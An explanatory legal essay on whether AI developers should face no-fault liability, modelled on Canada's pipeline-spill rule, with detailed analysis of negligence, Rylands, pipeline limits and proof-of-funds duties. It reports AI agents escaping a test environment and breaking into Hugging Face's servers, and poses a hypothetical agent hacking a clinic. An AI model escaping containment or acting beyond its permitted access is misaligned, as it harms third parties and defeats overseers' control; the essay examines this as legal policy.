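# Liability without fault for harm caused by AI: the Canadian pipeline-spill rule as a model

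## Paying for harm with and without fault

Civil liability law determines when someone who has suffered harm can make someone else pay for it. In most of Canada, as in other places whose law descends from English common law, the answer usually depends on fault. Whoever did the damage pays only if they meant to do it or took less care than the law requires. One unusually thorough exception in Canadian law makes a federally regulated pipeline company pay for a spill whether or not anyone was careless, up to a limit that is C$1 billion for the largest oil pipelines. Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to copy that rule for artificial intelligence, but the same question of who should pay for accidents that reasonable care did not prevent now comes up regularly about AI systems that act on their own.

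Suppose a company (the developer) trains an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps of its own, such as running code and using websites. The developer tests the agent as thoroughly as the best firms do, confines it to a closed set of machines and monitors its activity. The agent still exploits a flaw nobody knew about, reaches the internet and breaks into the booking system of a dental clinic that has never heard of the developer. It corrupts the database, and repairs and lost appointments cost the clinic C$80,000.

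Under negligence, which requires proof that the defendant took less care than the law requires, the clinic bears the whole C$80,000 loss. Under strict liability, which holds a defendant liable for harm it caused without proof of carelessness, the developer bears it. Once the loss has happened, the choice of rule affects who pays for it but not its size.

Something close to this happened in July 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models and datasets. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reported that the developers had not anticipated it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reported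 that the head of Hugging Face, Clement Delangue, wanted some way to hold companies to account for such mistakes but was not going to court for the time being. A public-interest law group did sue, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. This case is less clear-cut than the clinic's because OpenAI's care is itself in question. Negligence cases routinely involve arguments over what a company knew and which safeguards it had, and a strict liability rule would make most of those arguments irrelevant.

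### What the clinic would have to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and loss. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) considers how each applies to AI.

The developer owes the clinic a duty of care if its conduct could closely and directly affect the clinic and if harm was reasonably foreseeable. In Canadian law, "foreseeable" means more than possible but less than probable, a real risk that a reasonable person would not dismiss as far-fetched. The Institute doubts that this test works well for systems whose behaviour depends on data they have not yet processed. Whether harm was foreseeable also depends heavily on how broadly the risk is described. Nobody could have foreseen that this agent would use this flaw to reach this clinic, but after July 2026 it is hard to call it far-fetched that an agent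 capable of breaking into computers might break into a stranger's. The law firm Torys similarly writes in *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* that what counts as foreseeable may shift as people learn more about the risks.

Breach means that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in the same circumstances. The clinic's claim fails on this point because we have assumed that the developer followed good practice. Victims of careless developers have better prospects than the opacity of AI systems might suggest. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior points out that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without looking inside the software. But such an inference helps only when the developer was at fault. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer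 Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. He has cases like the clinic's in mind.

Causation has two parts. The clinic must first show that, more probably than not, the damage would not have happened but for the breach. Suppose the developer had skipped a test that would have caught this behaviour one time in three. The clinic could then prove carelessness and still lose, because the break-in would probably have happened anyway. Canadian courts apply this "but for" test with common sense and do not require scientific precision. They also recognise an exception, which the Supreme Court of Canada defined in *Clements v. Clements* (2012). If several careless defendants could each have caused the damage and the victim cannot show which of them did, proof that they added to the risk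 may be enough. As of April 2024, according to the British Columbia Law Institute, no Canadian negligence case since *Clements* had been decided on that exception.

The other part is remoteness, which means that a defendant does not pay for a kind of damage that was not a reasonably foreseeable result of the carelessness. A claim can meet every other requirement and still fail on remoteness, as Mr. Mustapha's did in the 2008 Supreme Court case excerpted in caselaw.ninja's *Negligence (General)*.

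Loss is the easiest of the four for the clinic, which has invoices and a list of cancelled appointments.

Under strict liability, the clinic no longer has to prove breach by showing what a reasonable developer would have done. Duty remains in a different form. The rule specifies who is liable to whom, so the clinic doesn't have to argue about how close its relationship with the developer was. The clinic must still prove causation and loss, but causation is easier to prove because the court considers what would have happened without the break-in, rather than what would have happened if the developer had been careful. The skipped test is therefore no longer relevant.

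Whether or not the law requires fault, the clinic must trace the intrusion to this developer's agent, and that may be the hardest thing it has to do. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach until nearly a week later, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If a developer with access to its own records can take that long, a dental clinic without access to them may never find out whom to sue.

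### Strict and absolute

In Canadian law, the words "strict" and "absolute" mean one thing in prosecutions and another in claims for money. The prosecution meaning comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city had hired a company to dispose of its garbage. The company covered some freshwater springs with fill and piled garbage on top, in a mound that sloped to within twenty feet of a creek, and the creek became polluted. The company was guilty of a pollution offence, and the question was whether the city was guilty too, even though the company had run the whole operation.

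Justice Dickson, writing for the Court, sorted offences into three categories. For true crimes, the prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind. For strict liability offences, the prosecutor must prove only the forbidden act, but the accused can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care, the defence of due diligence. For absolute liability offences, that defence is unavailable. Dickson put pollution in the strict liability category and ordered a new trial, at which the city could try to show that it had been diligent.

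He thought it fair to put the burden of proof on the accused because the accused, especially a large corporation, is usually the only one who knows what precautions it took. He had a moral and a factual objection to absolute liability. The moral objection was that punishing the blameless offends basic principles of penal law. The factual objection was that there was no evidence that absolute liability makes people more careful, since someone who already takes every reasonable precaution may have nothing left to add. The factual objection applies equally to compensation, but the moral one loses much of its force there. Someone has to pay the clinic's bill even if nobody is to blame, so the only choice is which of two blameless parties pays it.

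In claims for money, "strict" liability usually means that having taken care is no defence, though other defences may remain, such as that the victim brought the harm on itself. As far as care is concerned, civil strict liability is therefore the same as what a prosecutor would call absolute liability. The federal pipeline statute uses "absolute" to mean that a company is liable without proof of fault, up to a limit. A lawyer for the environmental group Ecojustice used "strict" in the prosecution sense when telling a Commons committee, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, that strict liability leaves open defences such as due diligence. Because usage varies, the label in a statute is a poor guide to which defences remain, and one has to read the statute's terms to find out.

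### Product liability, vicarious liability and compensation funds

Lawyers often mention three other arrangements in the same breath as strict liability. They differ from it in what the victim has to show.

Under product liability, manufacturers and sellers are liable for harm caused by defective products. Most American states apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its intended design. Software seldom has such defects. Every copy of the agent is the same, so the clinic's complaint would be about the design, and for design defects American courts use tests that the British Columbia Law Institute considers close to negligence. Under one test, a design is defective if an alternative design, at reasonable cost, would have reduced the risk. Under an older test, it is defective if the product was more dangerous than a consumer would expect, which is awkward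 to apply to a clinic that never bought the product. It is also still disputed whether an AI system is a product, a service, or both.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits on the job, even if the employer is not at fault. Somebody must still have committed a wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one because it is not a person in law. Some writers would treat it as a sort of employee anyway, but the Institute's committee was unconvinced. An employer is not liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic", such as using the company van as a party bus, so courts would need a way to tell when an AI agent had gone outside its authority. Without one, the committee thought, vicarious liability would have much the same effect as strict liability.

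A no-fault compensation fund has no defendant. In workers' compensation, for example, an injured worker applies to a fund that employers finance through premiums, and is paid after showing that the scheme covers the injury. If such a fund had existed for AI, the clinic could have claimed from it without finding out whose agent had broken in. Strict liability instead makes a particular party pay, and the amount grows with the harm that party causes.

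### *Rylands v. Fletcher* and its narrow life in Canada

Liability without fault dates back at least to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords made the owner pay although he had not been careless himself. According to the law firm Blake, Cassels & Graydon (2011), a claimant today typically has to show that the defendant put land to a "non-natural" use, brought onto it something likely to do mischief if it escaped, and let it escape, and that the escape damaged the claimant's property.

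American courts went further than *Rylands* and impose strict liability for "ultrahazardous" or "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting is the standard example. Liability depends on the danger of the activity, where *Rylands* requires an escape. Porcaro argues that this rule could apply to advanced AI as it stands, because some of the risk that AI creates for digital infrastructure will remain whatever its makers do. Whether AI meets the American tests for abnormal danger is a separate question, and a claimant in Canada would have trouble even raising it.

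From 1918 to 1984, a nickel refinery in Port Colborne, Ontario, emitted nickel oxide that settled in the soil of nearby properties. WeirFoulds' *Case Law Update* reports that some 7,000 owners brought a class action in 2001 and that a trial judge awarded them C$36 million in 2010. The judge reasoned that anyone who chooses a potentially hazardous activity takes on the risk of whatever damage it causes. The Ontario Court of Appeal reversed the award in *Smith v. Inco Limited, 2011 ONCA 628* (2011). It held that the common law has no free-standing rule of strict liability for extra-hazardous activities, and that a nickel refinery is not a non-natural use of land. Alexi's *What is the current state of the law on strict liability* reproduces a passage in which the court said that *Rylands* deals with things that go wrong and have unintended consequences, and does not reach every activity that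 carries an abnormal risk. Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada Denies Leave to Appeal in Smith v Inco* noted that the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, so the ruling stands.

That distinction is more favourable to the clinic than it was to the homeowners. The refinery was working normally throughout its sixty-six years of emissions, whereas an agent that gets out of a closed test environment is plainly something going wrong, and most people would call it an "escape". The rest of the rule is about land, however, and it is hard to see why a building full of computers would be a less natural use of land than a nickel refinery. *Smith v. Inco* binds only Ontario's courts, but the British Columbia Law Institute cites it as stating the law across common-law Canada, where *Rylands* remains law but has "very limited application". A Canadian who wants strict liability for AI would probably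 have to get it from a legislature, as landowners along pipelines did.

### The law that applies to AI now

Negligence is currently the default in Canada, and product claims outside Québec depend on it. Torys expects its existing categories (failure to warn, careless design and careless manufacture) to extend to AI. In Québec fault still matters, but statutory warranties and presumptions ease the claimant's burden of proof. A British Columbia tribunal also applied negligence in the country's best-known AI case. In 2024 it held Air Canada liable for its website chatbot's misstatement of company policy, because a company must take reasonable care that the information on its website is accurate. The British Columbia Law Institute's committee considered strict liability for AI and recommended against it, even for high-risk systems, although most responses to its consultation leaned towards strict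 liability for those systems.

American law has not settled who is liable when an AI agent breaks into another company unprompted, according to Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that current law would not make AI companies answer properly for what their systems do. Anthropic, a leading developer, has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against OpenAI in two days of October, eight from state attorneys general. The states' suits mention rogue agents and the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's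 testing of autonomous agents. However, their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety while its products harmed users, especially children. A court could accept that charge in full without deciding who must compensate a clinic that never used the product or read the claims.

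## What the Canadian pipeline rule requires

Suppose the dental clinic had lost its C$80,000 because of an oil spill rather than an AI agent. A pipeline running from Alberta into Saskatchewan leaks, oil seeps into the clinic's basement, and the clinic closes for a month. The pipeline company inspected the line on schedule and did nothing wrong. The clinic can still make the company pay if it shows that oil escaped from the pipeline and caused the loss.

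The clinic's right to the money comes from section 137 of the *Canadian Energy Regulator Act* (2019). Sections 138 to 143 mostly ensure that the money is available. These provisions apply only to pipelines that cross a provincial or national border, along with their tanks, pumps and other connected works. In 2015 officials told a House of Commons committee that such pipelines made up about 73,000 of Canada's 825,000 kilometres of pipeline. The provinces regulate the rest.

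### From C$40 million to C$1 billion

In 2010 a pipeline owned by Enbridge, a Calgary company, ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and spilled about 20,000 barrels of oil into the Kalamazoo River system. Ian Miron, a lawyer at Ecojustice, later wrote that Canada's strictest liability law at the time would have made Enbridge automatically liable for only C$40 million of the cost and let it dispute liability for the rest.

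In 2013 Canada's federal government promised to make operators of major crude oil pipelines keep C$1 billion on hand for clean-ups. In May 2014 it announced that they would also be liable up to that amount whether or not they were at fault, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Canada Imposes ‘Absolute Liability’ Rules on Pipeline Spills*. The announcement was partly meant to reassure the public, because ministers were weeks away from deciding on Northern Gateway, a proposed pipeline from the Alberta oil sands to the Pacific coast that many environmentalists and Indigenous groups opposed.

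Parliament passed the Pipeline Safety Act in June 2015, and it came into force on 19 June 2016. At first only five companies had a definite limit, of C$1 billion, according to Engineering News' *Canada’s pipeline operators on the hook as 'absolute liability' provisions kick in*. Parliament left the other companies' limits to regulations, which the government published in draft in October 2016 and in final form in summer 2018. Those limits took effect in July 2019. A month later the present Act replaced the National Energy Board with the Canada Energy Regulator and kept the liability provisions under new section numbers.

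### Liability with fault and without it

Section 137 first makes everyone whose fault or negligence led to the release liable for all the resulting loss, without limit. They are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the bill by degree of fault. Suppose a builder digs without checking for pipes and hits one whose route the pipeline company had marked wrongly. The clinic can collect its whole C$80,000 from the company, which then has to pursue the builder for his share. The company is also liable for the fault of any contractor it hires. A government lawyer explained in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #51 for Natural Resources in the 41st Parliament* that this was to stop a company from blaming its contractor and refusing to pay.

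Under subsection 4, if there is an "unintended or uncontrolled release" of oil, gas or any other commodity, the company that holds the federal authorization for the pipeline is liable up to its limit, without proof of fault or negligence. This is the Act's "absolute liability", and section 137 contains no exception for sabotage, earthquakes or the acts of strangers. In an example that Jeff Labonté, an official in the Department of Natural Resources, gave the committee, a construction worker who has nothing to do with the pipeline company breaks its pipe, and the company has to clean up and pay.

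The Canada Gazette's *Pipeline Financial Requirements Regulations* (2016) lists a prompt response, before anyone has determined fault, as one aim of the no-fault rule. Victims can therefore take the no-fault money first and argue about fault afterwards. They may never need to argue about it if the no-fault money covers every loss.

### Three kinds of loss

Both rules cover the same three kinds of loss. Actual loss or damage is what people suffer themselves, like the clinic's repairs and missed appointments. Response costs are what governments, Indigenous governing bodies or anyone else reasonably spend dealing with the release. Loss of non-use value is the loss of what a public resource is worth to people apart from any use they make of it. For example, some Canadians value the existence of polar bears or a remote park they never expect to see, and a spill can destroy part of what they value.

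Anyone may sue for their own loss or for what they spent on the response, but only the federal or a provincial government may sue for non-use value. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #53 for Natural Resources in the 41st Parliament*, the law professor Martin Olszynski said that the Supreme Court had left open the possibility of suits over environmental damage ten years earlier, but that he knew of no attempt by the federal government to bring one. He thought the lack of suits greatly weakened the deterrent effect of such laws.

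Olszynski also worried that some losses fit none of the categories. A wetland purifies water and holds back floods. People use those services, so losing them isn't a loss of non-use value, but no single person owns them or earns an income from them. According to the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Energy* (2015), a senator put this example to Greg Rickford, then Minister of Natural Resources, who replied that such losses would count as actual loss or damage. He may be right, but the Act covers only actual loss "incurred by any person", so a court would still have to decide who had incurred the loss.

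If there is not enough money to cover every claim, claims for actual loss are paid first, and those claimants share in proportion to their losses. Response costs come next, and non-use value comes last.

### The limits and where they came from

Parliament set the C$1 billion limit, and cabinet can raise it by regulation but not lower it. The other limits are in the Government of Canada's *Pipeline Financial Requirements Regulations* (2018).

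| What the company's pipelines carry | Size or type | Limit of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 250,000 barrels a day or more | C$1 billion |
| Oil | 50,000 to just under 250,000 barrels a day | C$300 million |
| Oil | Under 50,000 barrels a day | C$200 million |
| Gas | Risk value of 1,000,000 or more | C$200 million |
| Gas | Risk value of 15,000 to just under 1,000,000 | C$50 million |
| Gas | Risk value under 15,000 | C$10 million |
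| Other commodities | Liquid, or semi-solid across water | C$10 million |
| Other commodities | Gaseous, or semi-solid over land | C$5 million |
| Carbon dioxide or water | Any | C$5 million |

For oil, the owner's liability class depends on the pipeline's capacity, not the amount that actually flows. For gas, it depends on a "risk value", which is the square of the pipe's outside diameter in millimetres multiplied by its maximum pressure in megapascals. A pipe 500 millimetres across at 6 megapascals scores 1.5 million, which puts its owner in the C$200 million class. A pipe 100 millimetres across at 5 megapascals scores 50,000, for a limit of C$50 million. Officials considered the number of people living nearby one of the main influences on the severity of a gas accident, but they left it out of the formula because other standards already impose stricter operating requirements in populated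 areas.

Five of the 76 active companies listed in the Canada Energy Regulator's 2024–25 annual report have the C$1 billion limit. At the low end, the Canada Border Services Agency, which evidently has a small gas line, is liable for up to C$10 million.

The C$1 billion figure was a judgement, not the result of a formula. Officials told the Commons committee that they had looked at past spills, existing and proposed pipelines, and other countries' laws. The Kalamazoo spill, which cost a little over a billion dollars, was their "high-water mark". They also noted that a review panel had expected Northern Gateway to show C$950 million of financial capacity, and that an American oil spill fund covered up to US$1 billion per incident.

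The department based the lower limits more on statistics. It collected pipeline incidents from Canada, the United States and elsewhere, with their actual or estimated clean-up costs, and used cluster analysis to sort them into groups of similar cases. It concluded that the main risk factors were capacity for oil, and diameter and pressure for gas. Industry representatives objected that the classes were too broad and that actual pressure would be a better guide than maximum pressure. Other respondents wanted higher limits. The government kept the oil and gas limits it had first proposed but lowered the one for carbon dioxide and water, according to the Canada Gazette's *Pipeline Financial Requirements Regulations* (2018).

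Most of the limits are large compared with the cost of earlier releases in Canada. From 2007 to 2014, the costliest release from a federally regulated pipeline was a spill of 6,227 barrels of oil, at an estimated C$137 million. The next was 1,918 barrels, at C$42.2 million. Both figures work out to C$22,000 a barrel, so they seem to come from multiplying volume by a standard rate rather than adding up actual bills. The Kalamazoo spill cost about US$60,000 a barrel. A regulator that relied on the standard rate could badly misjudge the cost of a spill in a difficult location.

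### A spill that costs C$1.4 billion

Suppose a company in the top class has a very large spill, and neither it nor its contractors are at fault. Homes, farms and businesses lose C$700 million. Governments and others spend C$500 million on the response. Lost non-use value adds C$200 million if a government sues for it and a court accepts the estimate.

| C$ million | Loss | Company pays within its limit | Company pays if the regulator also orders the remaining response costs | Company pays if it was at fault |
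|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Response costs | 500 | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Non-use value | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

Private claimants are paid first and recover their full C$700 million. Responders get the remaining C$300 million, which leaves nothing for non-use value. But section 140 allows the regulator to order the company to reimburse reasonable response costs even above the limit, so the regulator could make the company pay responders the other C$200 million, though it has no such power for non-use value.

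The ranking gives private claimants less protection than it seems to. Suppose their losses were C$1.25 billion. They would share the C$1 billion and each recover 80% of their losses, so the clinic would receive C$64,000. The responders would get nothing within the limit, but the regulator could still order the company to repay them in full. The clinic has no equivalent way to recover money beyond the limit, except perhaps what it spent pumping out its own basement. To get the remaining C$16,000, it would have to prove that somebody was at fault.

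Nobody can calculate a claimant's proportional share until the total of all claims is known, and new claims can arrive for up to six years. Sections 137 to 143 contain no procedure for paying early claimants in the meantime.

The Canada Energy Regulator's own summary, *Emergency Management and the Polluter Pay Principle*, describes unlimited liability when the company is at fault and liability of C$1 billion for a major oil pipeline regardless of fault, with the possibility of orders above that. This is narrower than "oil companies pay everything", which is how people often sum up the rule. Rickford came close to that summary when he told senators that polluters should bear any cost of an incident. In the C$1.4 billion example, other people bear between C$200 million and C$400 million of the loss if the company is not at fault. The no-fault rule also applies only to the pipeline company,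 and not to its customers, who often own the oil in the pipe.

If another federal Act also makes the company liable for the release without proof of fault, the higher of the two limits applies, and if the other Act has no limit, the C$1 billion limit disappears. Labonté told the Commons committee that the Fisheries Act gives commercial fishers such an unlimited claim. Read literally, the rule could therefore remove the limit for every claimant if a spill ruined a commercial fishery, though no court seems to have ruled on this. The same reform took away governments' ability to recover certain response costs under the Fisheries Act without limit and without proving fault. They now have to use the pipeline rule instead, a change Miron called a step back.

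### Deadlines and recourse

A claimant must sue within three years of suffering the loss, and in any case within six years of the release. Senator Paul Massicotte asked what would happen to a farmer who discovers that a small leak has been running under remote land for ten years. Rickford answered that the six-year deadline applies only to no-fault claims and that a later claim would need proof of fault. But as worded, the deadline covers every claim under section 137, including claims based on fault. The farmer would probably have to bring an ordinary negligence suit, which the section leaves open. It is also unclear when a ten-year leak "occurred".

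A company that has paid without being at fault can still recover the money from whoever was responsible. In Labonté's example, it can sue the construction worker under ordinary tort law. This right is sometimes worth very little, since a company can't recover much of a C$500 million payout from one worker. The law also protects some of the people a company might want to sue. When Massicotte asked who pays if a farmer damages the pipe through a simple mistake while working his field, Rickford answered, "The pipeline company." Its agreement with the landowner must protect him from liability unless he was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

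### Proof of funds

Under section 138 of the Government of Canada's current text of the Act, every company must maintain enough financial resources to pay its full limit, because a right to C$1 billion is worth little if the company has only C$10 million. The regulator can demand a larger amount and need not consider non-use value when setting it. According to the National Energy Board's *Pipeline Financial Requirements Guidelines*, the regulator cannot excuse a company from this duty or lower a limit. The duty lasts until the regulator allows the company to abandon the pipeline.

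Very little of the money has to be cash. Companies can ordinarily choose the form, but the regulator can order a company to use particular kinds: insurance, escrow, letters or lines of credit, a parent company's guarantee, bonds, cash, or a share in a pooled fund. Oil companies and the owners of larger gas lines must keep 5% of the required amount readily accessible, which is C$50 million for a company in the top class. Owners of smaller gas lines and companies that carry other commodities must keep 2.5%. The government first proposed 10% for everyone. It lowered the requirement after companies explained that they use cash in the first days of a spill and claim on their insurance later, and after a second review of past spills showed that 5% would have covered the immediate costs.

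The government estimated that compliance would cost less than C$1 million a year across the whole country, because companies can choose the form of their financial resources. Most already had insurance and other such resources. It is less clear whether AI developers could buy comparable cover.

Companies may choose to set up a pooled fund among themselves. The fund must keep at least C$250 million readily accessible, and if a payment takes it below that level, the members have ten business days to top it up. When the government drafted the regulations, it knew of no industry fund of this kind.

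### When the company cannot or will not pay

Cabinet may "designate" a company under section 141 if the company doesn't have the money to deal with a spill, probably won't have it, or disobeys an order about the spill. The regulator can then take over the response or hand it to someone else. Neither the regulator nor its staff can be sued for how they carry out the response, and a third party has the same protection as long as it acts in good faith.

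Public money pays for this at first. Under section 142, the regulator must then make regulations, with the approval of the Treasury Board, to recover the money by charging the designated company, even beyond its liability limit. If that isn't enough, it must charge other companies that carry the same kind of commodity. After a crude oil spill, for example, other oil pipeline companies would have to pay, including those whose pipelines had never leaked. In effect, these companies guarantee the designated company's debt, but only for the money the government has chosen to advance.

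After designating a company, cabinet may set up a pipeline claims tribunal under section 143 if it thinks the extent of the damage and the tribunal's advantages over the courts justify one. The tribunal has at least three members, each a retired superior court judge or a lawyer (or, in Québec, a notary) of at least ten years' standing. It can decide claims on written submissions and doesn't have to follow the courts' rules of evidence. Claimants can still go to court. The regulator pays the awards out of public funds, up to a total set by the Minister of Finance, and regulations may allow interim payments. According to the Government of Canada's full text of the Act, those regulations cannot let the tribunal award anything for non-use value.

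The tribunal would be the most attractive part of the scheme for a victim with a small claim, but it depends on several discretionary decisions. Cabinet may designate the company and may then create the tribunal, and the Minister of Finance decides how much money is available to pay out. Miron told the Commons committee that the bill was best described as "polluter might pay". Officials defended the discretion by arguing that a tribunal would be heavy-handed for a spill that harmed only a few people. They also thought a takeover unlikely, because nothing in past incidents suggested that companies would refuse to act or run out of money. The government's review of past releases noted that no company had gone bankrupt because of one.

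### The offshore rule for drillers

Olszynski told the committee that most of the pipeline rule's liability wording came almost verbatim from an offshore drilling bill that the government had introduced shortly before. ABlawg, a University of Calgary law blog, compared the old and new offshore clauses. The old clause already made drillers liable up to a limit without proof of fault, and the new one added liability for loss of non-use value.

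Under the *Canada Oil and Gas Operations Act* (1985), the limit on liability without fault is currently C$1 billion for most offshore cases. On land, it is C$25 million in or within 200 metres of inland waters and C$10 million elsewhere. As with pipelines, liability for fault is unlimited, and the Act covers the same three kinds of loss and sets the same order of payment.

However, the offshore rule has a wider trigger, making a driller liable for debris and for discharges that the regulations allow, as well as for spills. The pipeline rule wouldn't cover anything like an authorized discharge, which is neither unintended nor uncontrolled. The offshore rule can therefore make a company pay for harm from normal, lawful operation, the kind of harm for which the homeowners in *Smith v. Inco* could not recover.

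The offshore rule also gives the regulator access to money before any harm occurs. Like a pipeline company, an offshore driller must show that it can pay its full liability limit. It must also provide C$100 million through a letter of credit, guarantee, bond or similar instrument, or join a pooled fund of at least C$250 million. The regulator can pay claims from that money before the claimant has sued anyone, and a court later deducts the payment from any award. The victim of a pipeline spill can get money from the regulator this way only if cabinet has first designated the company and set up a tribunal.

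### Is C$1 billion enough?

Critics of the limit mostly cite the 2010 Kalamazoo spill. By November 2014 Enbridge put its cost at US$1.21 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Enbridge Says 2010 Oil Spill Cleanup in Michigan Cost $1.21B* (2014). This included US$551.6 million for crews and equipment, US$227 million for environmental consultants and US$429.4 million for professional, regulatory and other costs. At the May 2014 exchange rate, the total was about C$1.32 billion, well above the C$1 billion limit that Parliament was about to adopt. Miron called the limit "inappropriately low" and pointed out that clean-up alone could exhaust it before any victim received compensation. In a debate recorded by openparliament.ca, the MP Guy Caron said that C$1 billion looked like "nothing more than a round number".

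Enbridge estimated that a worst-case spill from its Line 3 pipeline in Minnesota would cost US$1.4 billion, as reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Enbridge*. Its liability cover for that line was US$940 million at the time. The C$1 billion limit has no automatic adjustment for inflation. It was the same in the regulator's 2024–25 list as in 2016, so it has shrunk in real terms.

The usual reply is that the limit doesn't apply when the company is at fault, as Kalamazoo illustrates. The American pipeline regulator fined Enbridge US$3.7 million and found that it had broken several rules on pipeline management and operating procedures, according to The Narwhal's *Official Price of the Enbridge Kalamazoo Spill, A Whopping $1,039,000,000* (2013). Such findings don't settle a civil claim, but they would give claimants a strong case. If the same spill had happened in Canada under the present rule, Enbridge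 would probably have owed the full amount. The critics' comparison is also weak because much of the Kalamazoo bill was Enbridge's own cleanup spending. The Canadian limit restricts what a company owes to others, but the regulator can still require the company to clean up, whatever the cost.

This reply works for the size of the debt but helps less with collecting it. Above the limit, a victim must prove fault, with the delay and expense that the no-fault rule was supposed to spare them. The company also has no general duty to hold funds beyond its limit, and the same C$1 billion has to cover both its own clean-up and everyone else's claims. A government lawyer conceded that above C$1 billion "there's no backstop". Enbridge could pay for the Kalamazoo spill because it was large and well insured. Canadian Manufacturing's *Enbridge predicts US$62M fine for Kalamazoo River pipeline spill in 2010*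 reported that insurance covered most of the cost.

The limit therefore matters most when a spill is very costly and nobody is at fault. In the years the government studied, Canada's largest federal spill cost one-seventh of C$1 billion. For a company with few assets, proof of funds matters more than the limit, because without it even a successful claim might go unpaid.

### Has anyone used it?

No known court decision applies the no-fault clause. There is also no public sign that cabinet has designated a company or set up a claims tribunal, although a little-publicized order could have been missed.

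The most obvious occasion to use the rule came on 9 October 2018, when a gas pipeline belonging to Westcoast Energy, an Enbridge subsidiary, exploded near Prince George, British Columbia. The Lheidli T'enneh First Nation, whose reserve land the line crosses, sued the following February. It sought damages for nuisance, trespass and negligence, which are ordinary common-law claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Canada* (2019). It may have relied on these claims because the limits for gas companies didn't take effect until July 2019, although the Pipeline Safety Act had been in force for more than two years when the explosion happened. On that day, the law made Westcoast liable without fault up to a limit that was not yet in force. Its limit is now C$200 million.

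The First Nation could in any case easily allege fault, because the Transportation Safety Board concluded that Enbridge had not properly carried out a monitoring programme that would have found the cracked section of pipe. Westcoast received a C$40,000 fine. New West Record's *Lheidli T'enneh rejects Enbridge settlement, continues with 2018 pipeline explosion lawsuit* reports that the First Nation was still in court in March 2021, after settlement talks failed. It had spent two years in litigation even though the safety board's findings supported its case. A working no-fault claim might have shortened or avoided that litigation.

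The lack of reported cases is hard to interpret. A rule like this can work without anyone going to court, because a company that knows it will lose has good reason to pay early. Jim Donihee of the Canadian Energy Pipeline Association told the Commons committee that companies already paid hotel bills and other immediate costs as soon as something went wrong. Because they did this before the rule existed, quick payment since 2016 is weak evidence that the rule caused it.

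Proof of funds is the only part of the rule with a public record. The regulator reviews each company's financial plan and publishes the results. In its 2024–25 report, three of the five companies with the C$1 billion limit had full approval, Keystone had conditional approval, and Express Pipeline's plan was still under review.

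## Is deployed AI dangerous in the way that justifies dropping fault?

Liability usually depends on fault, so anyone who wants to drop fault for one activity has to explain what is different about it. For AI, the explanation draws on some or all of five premises:

1. The activity carries a serious risk that reasonable care does not remove.
2. The activity is not in common use.
3. Potential victims can do little to protect themselves.
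4. The defendant holds the evidence of fault, or nobody can find it.
5. Whoever profits from an activity should bear its costs.

Pipelines satisfy most of these premises. They sometimes leak despite regular inspection, the clinic cannot protect its basement from oil, and the company holds the inspection records and earns money by moving the oil. Pipelines are not rare, but Parliament still imposed liability without fault on the federal ones. It could do so because a legislature can choose which premises matter, while a court has to work with the test in earlier law.

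### The American test for abnormal danger

American courts take their test largely from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The second Restatement (1977) listed six factors for courts to weigh. The third (2010) replaced them with two requirements, which a class outline from Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Under the older list, an activity's value to the community could count against strict liability, but the drafters of the third Restatement deliberately left that factor out.

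The table gives judgements, not rulings, on how the six older factors apply to three systems. The first is a frontier model (among the most capable in existence) that acts as an agent, like the one that broke into the clinic. The second is a chatbot that answers an airline's customers. The third is a program that reads medical scans for a radiologist, who makes the final decision.

| Factor | Frontier agent | Customer-service chatbot | Medical image reader |
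|---|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk to people or property | Yes for computer systems, less clearly for people | Usually low | Moderate |
| Harm likely to be great | Possibly very great | Usually a small sum of money | Grave for the patient concerned |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Probably true | Mostly false | True, but also true of radiologists |
| Not in common use | True only of experimental models | False | Increasingly false |
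| Unsuited to the place where it happens | Barely applies to software | No | No |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed | No | No |

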